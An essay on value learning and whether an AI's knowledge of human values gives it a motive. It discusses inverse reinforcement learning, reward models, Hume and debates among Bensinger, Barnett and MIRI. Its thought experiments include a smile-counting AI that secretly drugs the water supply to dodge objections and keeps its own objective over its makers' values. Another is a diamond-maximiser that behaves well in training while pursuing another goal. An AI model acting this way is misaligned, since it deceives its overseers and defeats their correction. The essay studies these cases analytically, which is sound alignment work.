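# Whether learned representations of human values can motivate an AI, or need an added motivational component

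## What value learning recovers, and why acting on it is a further question

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people value from data such as their behaviour, choices or writing, so that nobody has to specify those values by hand. Its two main families of methods are inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and preference learning. IRL infers the reward function that best explains an observed agent's behaviour, where a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or outcome. Preference learning fits a scoring function to people's choices between options, and language model developers use it to bring their models' answers closer to what users like.

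Value learning is attractive because hand-written rewards can encourage behavior the designers didn't want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a trained agent never finished the course because it could get a high score by crashing round in circles. The idea is that a machine that could infer what its designers wanted would make such mistakes less often.

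Inferring what someone wants and acting on it are separate steps, but the literature often treats them as one. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes value learners as systems that learn human values and then try to act according to them. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explicitly assumes that the AI has the goal of maximising whatever values it has learned. It is disputed whether this assumption is justified. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a machine could know human values perfectly and be indifferent to them. Others hold that judging something good already involves being moved by it. Engineers mostly add the motive themselves, as a fixed goal or a reward, while others think that a system trained on good behaviour needs no added motive. These positions all concern what happens to the output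 of value learning, so the nature of that output matters.

### From behaviour to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour.

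In a simple example, a person stands at a kitchen door and can walk left to the kettle or right to the coffee machine. The door, the kettle and the coffee machine are the states, and walking left and walking right are the actions. The person walks left every morning, and that regularity is the policy. The algorithm receives the states, the actions, the rules for getting from one state to another, and the policy. It has to assign each state a number so that walking left is the best action.

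Going to the kettle is optimal if the kettle is worth 1 and everything else 0, or if the kettle is worth 5 instead. It is also optimal if the kettle is worth 0 and the coffee machine −1, which describes someone who is indifferent to tea but avoids coffee. Even a reward of 0 everywhere fits, because every policy is then equally good. These rewards can describe quite different people. If the kitchen also had a water tap worth 0, the tea lover would still go to the kettle, but the coffee avoider would have no reason to prefer it to the tap.

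Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit. In the version that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents, a person who always takes action a₁ is behaving optimally if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run worth of each state for someone who keeps taking a₁. The bracket in front compares where a₁ leads next with where a would lead. The condition therefore means that no single departure from a₁ would take the person anywhere better. If R is zero, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which always holds.

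Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. Among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, they favoured those that make the observed action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and those that keep rewards small and set most of them to zero. These preferences are sensible, and together they make the search a linear programme that can be solved efficiently, but nothing the person did in the kitchen supports them.

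*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which behaviour is best. Better evidence can resolve some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show how to identify the reward for agents whose choices contain a certain kind of randomness, given demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, of which the water tap is a crude example.

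### From choices to a score

People do not always choose the best option, so most methods assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often than worse ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the usual formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × reward), with β ≥ 0. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the person chooses at random when β = 0 and always takes the best option in the limit as β goes to infinity. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the formula to many kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of alternatives, even when nobody laid the alternatives out. For example, it treats a demonstration as a choice of one path over all the others the person could have taken.

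With only two options on the table, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. With β folded into the scores, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee 88 times in 100. Then r(tea) − r(coffee) = ln(88/12), or about 2. Scores of 2 and 0 reproduce these choices, and so do scores of 102 and 100, because only the difference enters the formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes the general point that adding the same constant to every score leaves all predictions unchanged.

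For language models, the options are pieces of text, and a neural network called a reward model computes the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard way to build one. Engineers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace the layer that produces the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network on pairs of answers to the same prompt, adjusting it so that the answer people preferred scores higher. The adjustments shrink as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's.

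According to Pukdee and colleagues, comparison data encode only the probability that one option beats another in a given context. If underlying scores generate the choices, training can recover those probabilities exactly, given enough data; otherwise, it finds the nearest set of probabilities that the Bradley–Terry form allows. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways the assumption of underlying scores can fail. First, people's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Second, the choices may come from people with different preferences. If the 100 drinks had gone to 100 customers, 88 of whom never drink coffee and 12 of whom never drink tea, the fitted gap would still be 2, but it would describe none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons,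 and warns against reading the Bradley–Terry model as a claim that human values are numbers on a line.

### What the score leaves out

Even for a single, consistent tea drinker, the gap of 2 depends on an assumption about how liking turns into choosing. Once β is back in the formula, the data determine only the product of β and the gap. A gap of 2 with β = 1 fits the 88 teas, and so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 4. So does a gap of −2 with β = −1, which describes someone who likes coffee better but tends to choose the drink they like less. The standard formula excludes this case by requiring β to be at least zero, which is a reasonable assumption about people but one that no record of their drinks could confirm.

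Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of this observation. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and outputs a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always output the observed behaviour. The behaviour is therefore consistent with a person who has no values and follows a fixed routine, and also with a person who has the opposite of the true values but is bad at pursuing them in exactly the right way.

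Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The empty-values explanation is among the simplest available, and flipping the signs of both parts of any sensible account of a person gives another account that is about equally simple. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible account is much more complex than the silly ones. The whole result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language. Even with these qualifications, an observer choosing among the accounts needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

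People evidently have such assumptions, since they constantly infer what others want and agree fairly well. Sotala mentions an experiment called Less Is More, in which children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. Any adult can see that these children want more treats, but a method that assumed their choices reflect what they want would conclude that they want fewer.

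A score also leaves out why somebody values a thing. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination only because she values not having the flu. An IRL system might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding for her. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome is its worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values. Suppose, with invented figures, that flu counts as −10, no flu counts as 0, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The vaccination is then worth nothing for its own sake and 2 for its effect, but the score records only the total of 2. A cup of tea that she enjoys for itself could have the same score. If a new strain made the vaccine useless, its value to Miriam would drop to zero, but a system that had copied only the 2 would keep arranging vaccinations.

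Sotala uses a legal case to make a similar complaint. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the space above the land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. Intuitively, landowners lost little of what they cared about in owning land. A preference for unlimited ownership upwards, without the reasons behind it, could not have guided that decision.

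Richer formats recover some of this. De Font-Reaulx proposes networks that link outcomes to the further outcomes they serve. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give each value its own entry in a list of rewards and learn separate weights for each agent. This could distinguish someone who drinks tea for the taste from someone who drinks it for the price. They object that other methods leave values implicit in the behaviour a system learns to copy.

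Sometimes no reward function of a given kind can capture a person's preferences. Suppose someone is happy to drink tea in both the morning and the evening, or coffee both times, but dislikes mixing them. If the reward depends only on the time of day and the drink, the two acceptable plans have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair of plans includes each drink once at each time. So the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than both of the others. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, report a general theorem that for some ways of sorting policies into good and bad, no reward function based only on the current state can express the sorting.

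Whether people value what they ought to is a separate question from what they do value, though the word "value" makes the two easy to confuse. David Hume observed that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless some premise about what ought to be is added. Armstrong and Mindermann liken their theorem to Hume's gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because a person's reward function, if there is one, is another fact about that person, and Hume's gap would remain even if an AI inferred that function perfectly. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only out of a false belief that it is nearly harmless. Neither greater accuracy about the person's current wants nor a stronger motive to act on them will answer that, since a machine could learn a cruel person's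 values without error and pursue them tirelessly.

### The same number in four systems

Set those doubts aside and suppose the gap of 2 is exactly right. It can then go into several quite different machines.

A café's stock system uses the gap between the learned scores for tea and coffee to forecast the person's orders. It reports an expected 44 tea orders out of the next 50. A serving robot uses the same gap to choose the drink with the higher score, and serves the person tea. If it always does this, it will be wrong the 12 times in 100 when the person would have chosen coffee, unless those choices were slips. Deciding whether they were slips raises the planner problem again. Another robot, designed to adopt the person's tastes as its own, drinks the tea itself. It can use the score this way because the score is attached to the option "tea" and doesn't specify who should drink it.

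The last machine sets prices. Suppose each extra pound on tea takes 2 off its score, and the café otherwise earns the same on both drinks. With a surcharge of s pounds, the chance that the person still orders tea is 1/(1 + exp(−(2 − 2s))), and the extra takings per order are s times that chance. These peak at a surcharge of £1, where the person orders tea half the time and the café collects an extra 50p per order on average. The person either pays more for the drink they like or settles for the other one. The pricing system depends on an accurate score as much as the serving robot does, but uses it to the person's disadvantage.

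The score alone doesn't determine how these machines behave. Their behaviour also depends on what they compute from the score, which actions they have available, and what they are set up to make large or small. Armstrong and Mindermann introduced the idea of a planner to describe people, but it applies to machines too. A reward function produces no behaviour until a planner takes it as input, and a planner that looks for the lowest score will use an excellent account of someone's values to reliably thwart them.

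A reward function is by definition what an agent maximises, so inferring one means inferring a motive, but that motive is the observed person's. In their abstract, Ng and Russell gave IRL two uses, and only the first passes the motive on. An apprentice system can maximise the inferred reward to acquire a skill. A scientist can also use IRL to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, such as what a foraging bee is after, without being motivated to pursue that reward.

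### Belief, desire and what it takes to motivate a machine

Philosophers would call the difference between the forecaster and the serving robot a difference in direction of fit. On the familiar account, which *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) sets out and defends, beliefs represent the world and desires motivate agents to change it. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit because it is correct if it matches how things are, while a desire has a world-to-mind direction because it is satisfied if things come to match it. If the stock system forecasts 44 teas and the person orders 30, the forecast is wrong and should be revised. If the serving robot finds coffee in front of the person, the drink is what needs correcting, so the cups should be swapped.

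A descriptive representation is an internal state whose function is to register how things are, including what people value, while a directive representation's function is to guide action to bring about what it represents. The same content, such as "this person prefers tea", can serve in either role.

Many philosophers think that some mental states have both directions of fit, and some call these states "besires". *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* argues against this view with a case of temptation, in which someone wants a cigarette while believing that there is no reason at all to smoke. That would be odd if wanting were itself a way of representing reasons. If followers of Hume are right that belief alone never moves anyone, an AI that has learned a description of human values still needs a motive from somewhere else. If some states have both directions of fit, the AI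 might acquire the description and the motive together.

Motivation in a machine needs a definition that does not depend on feelings, and Abel and Ho supply most of one. In their account, goals control behaviour by steering an agent towards actions likely to achieve them, and they combine with whatever the agent knows about the world. Experimenters test for goals in rats by letting a rat learn to run to water in a maze and then moving the water. A rat that soon stops visiting the old spot gives evidence of a goal, while one that keeps running there has a habit.

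A represented value motivates a machine, in the sense used here, when it selects actions that realise that value across varied circumstances and despite competing pulls. A robot that presses the kettle switch at eight o'clock looks motivated to make tea as long as the kettle works. If the kettle breaks and the robot boils water in a pan instead, the goal of making tea is helping to select its actions. Competing pulls matter because almost anything can steer behaviour when nothing opposes it. If the coffee machine is closer, or the battery is low, a value with motivating force should still determine what the robot does some of the time, and more often as the competing pull weakens. A motive can be outweighed and still be a motive, but a machine that only printed "I want to serve tea" and did nothing else under any conditions would not have even an outweighed one. Abel and Ho use "desire" more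 broadly, for states that may never affect behaviour.

None of this requires anything like a felt urge. Hume allowed for "calm passions" that operate unnoticed in the mind, and a directive representation in a machine could operate the same way.

### Where a representation of values can sit

Where to look for what the definition describes depends on how the system is built. A representation of human values may be a belief in a world model, the part of a system that predicts how things are and what will happen. The café's forecast is one example, and whatever allows a language model to predict that a betrayal will upset a character in a story is another. Such a belief affects action only if another part of the system uses it, and that use may help people or harm them.

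The learned representation may instead be a separate scoring function, such as a reward model. This looks more like a motive, because it ranks outputs as better or worse. But a reward model only takes in a piece of text and returns a number. Engineers can use that number to choose the best of several answers, train another network, or draw a chart, and they can also reverse its sign. Abel and Ho remark that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and that reward numbers acquire meaning only through the preferences they refer to. One well-known design, the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), connects the learned values to action by definition. The robot's reward is the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

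The remaining possibility is that the values are part of the structure of the policy itself, somewhere between the system's inputs and its actions. Sotala describes an early example, the network DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Researchers examined its internal states for Space Invaders and found that situations of similar value lay close together even when they looked different on the screen, while situations that looked alike but differed in value lay further apart. The network had learned to organise its representation of the game around value without being given a table of good and bad positions, and it used that representation to choose its moves.

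A trained network's internal states are the most promising place to find a directive representation, meaning one that guides action, but they are also where it is easiest to misidentify one. An observer can extract a lot of information from a large network, and some of it may play no part in a given decision. A language model can involve three things at once: knowledge of human values from the text it learned to predict, a reward model that shaped it during training, and the dispositions that training left in its policy. These may not agree. The model may accurately predict that people would disapprove of an answer and give it anyway. To find out whether an internal state that tracks disapproval affects what the model does, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes.

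## The view that an AI can know human values without caring about them

Suppose researchers find the internal state that a language model uses to track what people would disapprove of. According to a view that goes back to David Hume, however accurate that state is, the model will act on it only if it also has some goal that people's disapproval helps or hinders. Some of the best-known warnings about advanced AI depend on a version of this view, although they were written with machines unlike today's language models in mind.

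### Hume's argument, applied to a machine

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that we can use reason to discover that one thing causes another, but that this discovery doesn't motivate us if we are indifferent to both. Knowing that a road leads to the coast motivates someone to take it only if they want something at the coast. Hume accepted the consequence that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

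Michael Smith gave an influential modern defence of the view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He explains direction of fit by how a state responds to evidence: the sight of an empty kettle tends to end the belief that it is full, but not the desire that it be full, which disposes its owner to fill it. An argument about value learning can start from there:

1. Anything that acts for a reason has a goal.
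2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit, and such a state is a desire.
3. A belief has to fit the world, so no belief is a desire, and no belief produces a desire without the help of another desire.
4. A learned model of human values is a set of beliefs about people.
5. Therefore, a learned model of human values moves a system to act only if the system already wants something on which those beliefs bear.

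On this view, knowing human values can greatly change what a system does, as it did with the café's pricing machine, but a goal the system already has determines the direction of the change.

The most disputed premise is the third, especially its second half. If Smith's argument works, it shows that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason, but not where the desire came from. Thomas Nagel had argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires result from recognising a reason. If someone sees that an act will serve their future interests and does it, we can say they wanted to, but on Nagel's account the desire may come from seeing this. Motivational internalists hold a similar view about moral judgements.

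Value learning is a favourable case for the Humean, however, because it produces reports about people, such as "most people here think cruelty is wrong", rather than moral judgements, such as "cruelty is wrong". An anthropologist can describe a code of honour in detail and predict who will fight a duel over what without feeling any pull to fight one. Even an internalist, who thinks that moral judgements motivate, can agree that reports about other people's judgements don't.

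### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such an AI could be as good at physics and psychology as any other, because both would help it keep counting.

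Bostrom says "almost" because there are exceptions, such as an agent too simple to hold a complicated goal. He also points out that the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong. An agent might plan very well but lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths, or it might grasp them but have stronger desires that override them.

If the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But the thesis is only about which agents could exist, not how likely a particular training method is to produce each one. A superintelligence whose goal is to count grains of sand could be possible but unlikely, as is a professor of ethics with the same goal.

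### Bensinger's genie

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* answers a common reply to warnings about AI, that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. In his story, someone asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil their values, and the result is a disaster. The genie understands the wish perfectly and is neither weak nor malicious, but it acts on its own objective, which the wish did not change.

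Bensinger distinguishes the first version of an AI, the seed, from the superintelligence it later turns itself into. Programmers write the seed's utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, when neither they nor the seed understand human values well. By the time the system understands them, it already uses that function to make decisions. It could rewrite itself to serve its makers' real intentions, and could predict that they would want it to, but it will do so only if its current function scores that change highly.

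The standard formula for such an agent makes the reasoning easy to follow. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability it gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is its score for that outcome. When the agent learns about the world, including what people value, P changes and U stays as it was.

Suppose that U counts smiles (the figures here are invented). The system expects 600 smiles a day if it asks people what would improve their lives, and 900 if it puts a euphoric drug in the water supply. It then learns that almost everyone would object to the drug and that many would stop drinking tap water, so its forecast for drugging the water openly drops to 500. It still expects 900 if it drugs the water in secret, so its better understanding of people leads it to hide the drug.

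The system uses the same comparison to decide whether to adopt its makers' values. If it adopted them, it would later ask people what they wanted, which would produce 600 smiles. Keeping its present objective would produce 900. Since it scores both options by its present objective, it keeps that objective.

Bensinger considers instructing the seed AI to switch to human values as soon as it is clever enough to understand them. The programmers would have to write that instruction in a form the AI already acts on and include criteria for recognising the right values. If they made a mistake in the criteria, the AI would adopt the wrong values. If they got the criteria right, they would already have solved the problem they hoped to leave to the AI.

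Richard Loosemore, one of the critics Bensinger was answering, replied that he was making a different objection. He found it incredible that an AI could insist it was making people happy while all of them told it to stop, yet reason coherently enough to outwit them. This objection has some merit against an AI whose goal is happiness as the AI itself understands it, since anyone who understands happiness knows that people's own opinions about their happiness count. The smile-counter is coherent, though, because it predicts the protests correctly and has no goal that they contradict.

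### Contraception

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made a related argument in its 2017 technical agenda, using humans as an analogy. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but this hasn't made them abhor contraceptives. MIRI concluded that an AI able to work out its designers' goals won't pursue them for that reason alone, and that somebody must deliberately build it to do so. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes the passage.

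The example of human evolution shows that a mind can understand the process that made it without being motivated by that understanding. It is less useful for predicting what AI will be like, because selection shaped human desires long before anyone had a concept of reproductive fitness, so it could not have attached a desire to that concept. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm from text before developers train their behavior. This difference matters to Joe Carlsmith's more hopeful account.

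Natural selection also gave humans motives, including appetites for sex and sweet food. These appetites used to serve reproduction fairly well, and they persisted after the arrival of contraceptives and confectionery. On this analogy, a trained AI would care about something, and the worry is that it would be only close to what its makers wanted.

### What GPT-4 changed

Bensinger's essay assumed that nobody could use a finished superintelligence's understanding of values to help write the seed. By 2023 this assumption looked weaker, because OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could discuss human values sensibly without being a superintelligence. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude that alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend, was easier than they had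 thought.

Barnett separates three things that an AI's makers might want. The first is an AI that understands human values, meaning it has a good model of them. The second is a legible function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. The third is an AI that cares about that function, meaning it tries to bring about outcomes that score well. Understanding doesn't guarantee a legible function, because an AI that understood human values could lie about them or stay silent.

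He claims that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He agrees that MIRI never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people, but he says MIRI used to regard getting such answers from an AI as a hard problem in its own right. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. In a 2017 talk, Soares called a scene in *Fantasia* fairly realistic. In it, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom fills a cauldron and floods the room, with no regard for anything else Mickey wanted.

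Barnett also points out that the title of Bensinger's essay is easy to misread. The genie cares too much about the objective its makers gave it and maximises it exactly, but it doesn't care what they meant by it. He is right about this. The smile-counter, for example, does exactly what its U specifies. An AI can therefore go wrong in two ways. Its makers may write down an objective that fails to capture what they want, or they may write down a good one and end up with a system that pursues something else. Bensinger's essay was mostly about the first problem. A legible function that scored outcomes as people do would help a great deal with that problem but would not directly address the second.

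In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguishes getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and considers only the second theoretically hard. He thinks the complexity of human values makes the second task harder because there is more to get into the preferences, and so more that can go wrong. Good predictions are necessary too, but he compares progress on them to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

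Soares recalled telling people at an AI company around 2021 or 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's answers didn't surprise him. He also doubted that Barnett's function was the one MIRI had wanted. He distinguished knowing what to do when a woman in labour needs a lift and the car has a flat tyre from picking out a concept that would still lead to good outcomes if a very powerful system optimised for it. He thinks people can't pick out such a concept directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly by specifying a process for working out what they value. He considers choosing the right target the smaller part of the problem, and has estimated that being able to aim an AI at any chosen target is at least 80 per cent of it.

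Barnett complained that his critics were attacking a claim he had explicitly disowned. He seems to be right on the narrow question. Getting a usable score for outcomes was once an open problem, and his critics mostly explain why solving it matters less than he thinks. But the function he describes is only about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. One commenter said that a program could also call a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Another replied that a stranger lacks context and is slow, while an AI could consult a language model built into its own reasoning at every step. That is a real advantage, but only if something in the AI makes it act on the advice.

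A year later, Barnett conceded that careless wording had invited the misreading, and he restated his point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he wrote, many people concerned with AI safety imagined that an AI would follow its assigned goal rigidly to some disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what their users mean. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) makes the bolder claim that people can now convey their intentions and preferences to a computer. Conveying a preference isn't the same as producing a motive, but Barnett's restatement does bear on motives, because a system that regularly does what people mean, in cases nobody prepared it for, shows some of the behaviour that having a motive requires.

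Participants disagreed about how much such behaviour reveals. A commenter defending MIRI's position imagined a computer of unlimited power that predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole universe. It would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4, yet nothing inside it would correspond to the concept of human values, let alone a wish to promote them. Good answers alone are therefore weak evidence of caring. But no real network could work that way, because its capacity is limited and it has to find shortcuts, which may well include human concepts. The same commenter accepted that studies of networks' internal workings would be relevant evidence. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Developers score models on their predictions, but that doesn't settle how the models work inside.

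### Why beliefs might improve when preferences don't

Bensinger made an argument in the thread that applies to trained systems as well as programmed ones. Reality, he wrote, "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and its failures in both will create pressure to fix the same defect. An AI that places no value on human welfare can still excel at both. So an AI could build a very detailed picture of the economy from good reasoning habits and some starting facts, but no comparable shortcut would make it want the economy to be in a particular state.

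He illustrated this with an AI whose makers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI might end up wanting to calculate digits of pi, but believe that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It would then make diamonds throughout its training, and nothing in the training would penalise it. Bensinger also thinks that partly instilling the right goal doesn't help much. Coming to like carbon atoms doesn't lead an AI to like diamonds, whereas an AI with half of the skills it needs has a reason to acquire the rest.

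A sceptical commenter replied that developers decide which errors training penalises. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, then training penalises bad conduct as much as false belief. Training also corrects subtler errors as it goes on. A model that has learned never to lie will be penalised for refusing to lie when a lie would save someone from a murderer, and will have to learn the exception.

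This reply seems right about anything the examples can distinguish, so it weakens Bensinger's point about half a success. The pi-calculator is a harder case because it behaves perfectly in training, so no score based only on behavior can distinguish it from a machine that wants diamonds for their own sake. However, it has to form a fairly elaborate plan, and whether training produces such plans is a separate question.

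### "Caring doesn't come free"

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) restates the view for AI systems that developers train rather than program line by line. Its page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* accepts that such systems may acquire humanlike preferences and may even behave very well for now. But it argues that this won't save anyone once the AI is far more capable than people, because an AI can behave well 95 per cent of the time for many reasons unrelated to being 95 per cent good.

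The page describes, for the sake of argument, an AI that picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", one of millions of preferences, and spends a billionth of the universe's resources on it. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the moral outlook of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences could also distort this one, much as humans who love nature might still want to remove the parasites.

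The AI in these examples cares about people, but in a way that turns out badly for them, unlike Bensinger's genie, which was indifferent to what its makers meant. The page gives vivid examples of how caring can go wrong but little evidence of how often it would. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples are illustrations, not predictions, and that they don't really expect AI to get even this far. They also accept that an AI could in principle understand what "do what we mean" involves and be motivated to do it, so that nobody would have to list every human value. But they argue that current training methods are too crude to produce such an AI.

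Others dispute that pessimism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's account of doom can't be falsified. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises one of the book's central arguments, that AIs built with today's methods would be too alien to be safe.

### When there is no separate objective

The argument is sound for the smile-counter because its designers gave it two parts. Learning improves P, but the objective is in U, and no information passes between them unless someone connects them. Designers could instead write a U that refers to whatever people turn out to value. Better knowledge of people would then improve the system's conduct, but the goal would still have come from the designers.

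A trained network need not separate what it knows about values from what motivates it. A language model consists of adjustable numbers, and training can change all of them together to improve a single score. Developers don't write a separate utility function that stays fixed while the model learns. Some of the numbers that let a model recognise a cruel request may also make it refuse.

Humeans can accept this. On Smith's account, a desire is a state with a certain disposition, and it doesn't need a separate component. Suppose that recognising a request as cruel reliably leads a network to refuse it, in varied circumstances and despite competing pressures. A Humean would say that the network has a desire as well as a belief, and would be right that the belief alone didn't cause the refusal. But the same training would have produced both, so engineers wouldn't need to add a motivational component.

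The conclusion that a trained network may know human values without caring about them requires the premise that whatever gives the network an accurate grasp of those values doesn't determine what it is disposed to pursue. This is plausible for the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The model is rewarded as much for predicting a torturer's next sentence as for predicting a nurse's, so accuracy alone doesn't favour kindness. Developers then train the model's conduct, and this stage can penalise a cruel answer as heavily as a false one. The premise must then be narrower, namely that among all the dispositions that would score equally well, training tends to pick one other than concern for people.

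One commenter on Barnett's post explained that if training finds roughly the simplest disposition that fits the examples, the outcome depends on how simple concern for people is compared with its rivals, given everything the network already knows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it takes 40 bits to specify "do what people value" in terms of the network's existing concepts, and 30 bits to specify "do what the graders approve of". If each extra bit halves a disposition's chances, the second is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as the first. If the network's understanding then improves until the two take 20 bits and 10 bits, both become much easier to specify, but the odds between them stay the same. On this reckoning, understanding human values better would not make a network any more likely to care about them. But if the figures were reversed, concern for people would be the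 more likely disposition by the same factor, and neither Hume nor Bostrom gives any reason to prefer one set of figures to the other.

Bensinger's claim that a system will keep its first objective also becomes less certain. The smile-counter keeps its objective because it scores every proposed change by counting smiles. A network with many dispositions, some favouring honesty and others approval, may have no single score for judging changes to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if an AI picked up a preference for people getting what they want, it would probably lose it once it began to reflect on and modify itself. They can also consistently believe that the genie would never change, provided that a single explicit objective is stable and a mix of trained preferences isn't. But then the genie's stability isn't evidence of what a network with such a mix would end up wanting.

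## The view that moral judgment motivates by itself

Hume's argument is most convincing for beliefs about how things are, such as the belief that a road leads to the coast. The judgement that one ought to do something seems different, because people who make it usually feel some pull to act. In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (2013), Bromwich imagines a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you persuade him that he morally ought to, and he says that now the question is settled, he is going home to bed. When you ask about voting, he replies that he knows he ought to vote but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do it. Most people would be baffled and would suspect that he hadn't really accepted the conclusion.

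If moral judgment motivates by itself, nobody can make a moral judgment and be completely indifferent to it, and the same should be true of machines. An AI that judged it wrong to hurt people would already have some motive not to hurt them, so its designers wouldn't need to add one.

### What internalists claim

Bromwich defends the strong form of motivational internalism, on which, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges "I morally ought to do this" is motivated to do it. Externalists deny that the link is necessary, and can explain the usual connection by a further desire, such as wanting to do right or wanting the neighbours' good opinion. Many internalists accept only a conditional form, on which the judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or who meet some similar condition. Michael Smith's version, for example, allows that a severely depressed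 mother could sincerely judge that she ought to feed her baby and have no motivation to do it.

Even strong internalists need only say that moral judgment brings some motivation, which other motives may outweigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motivation doesn't ordinarily override everything else.

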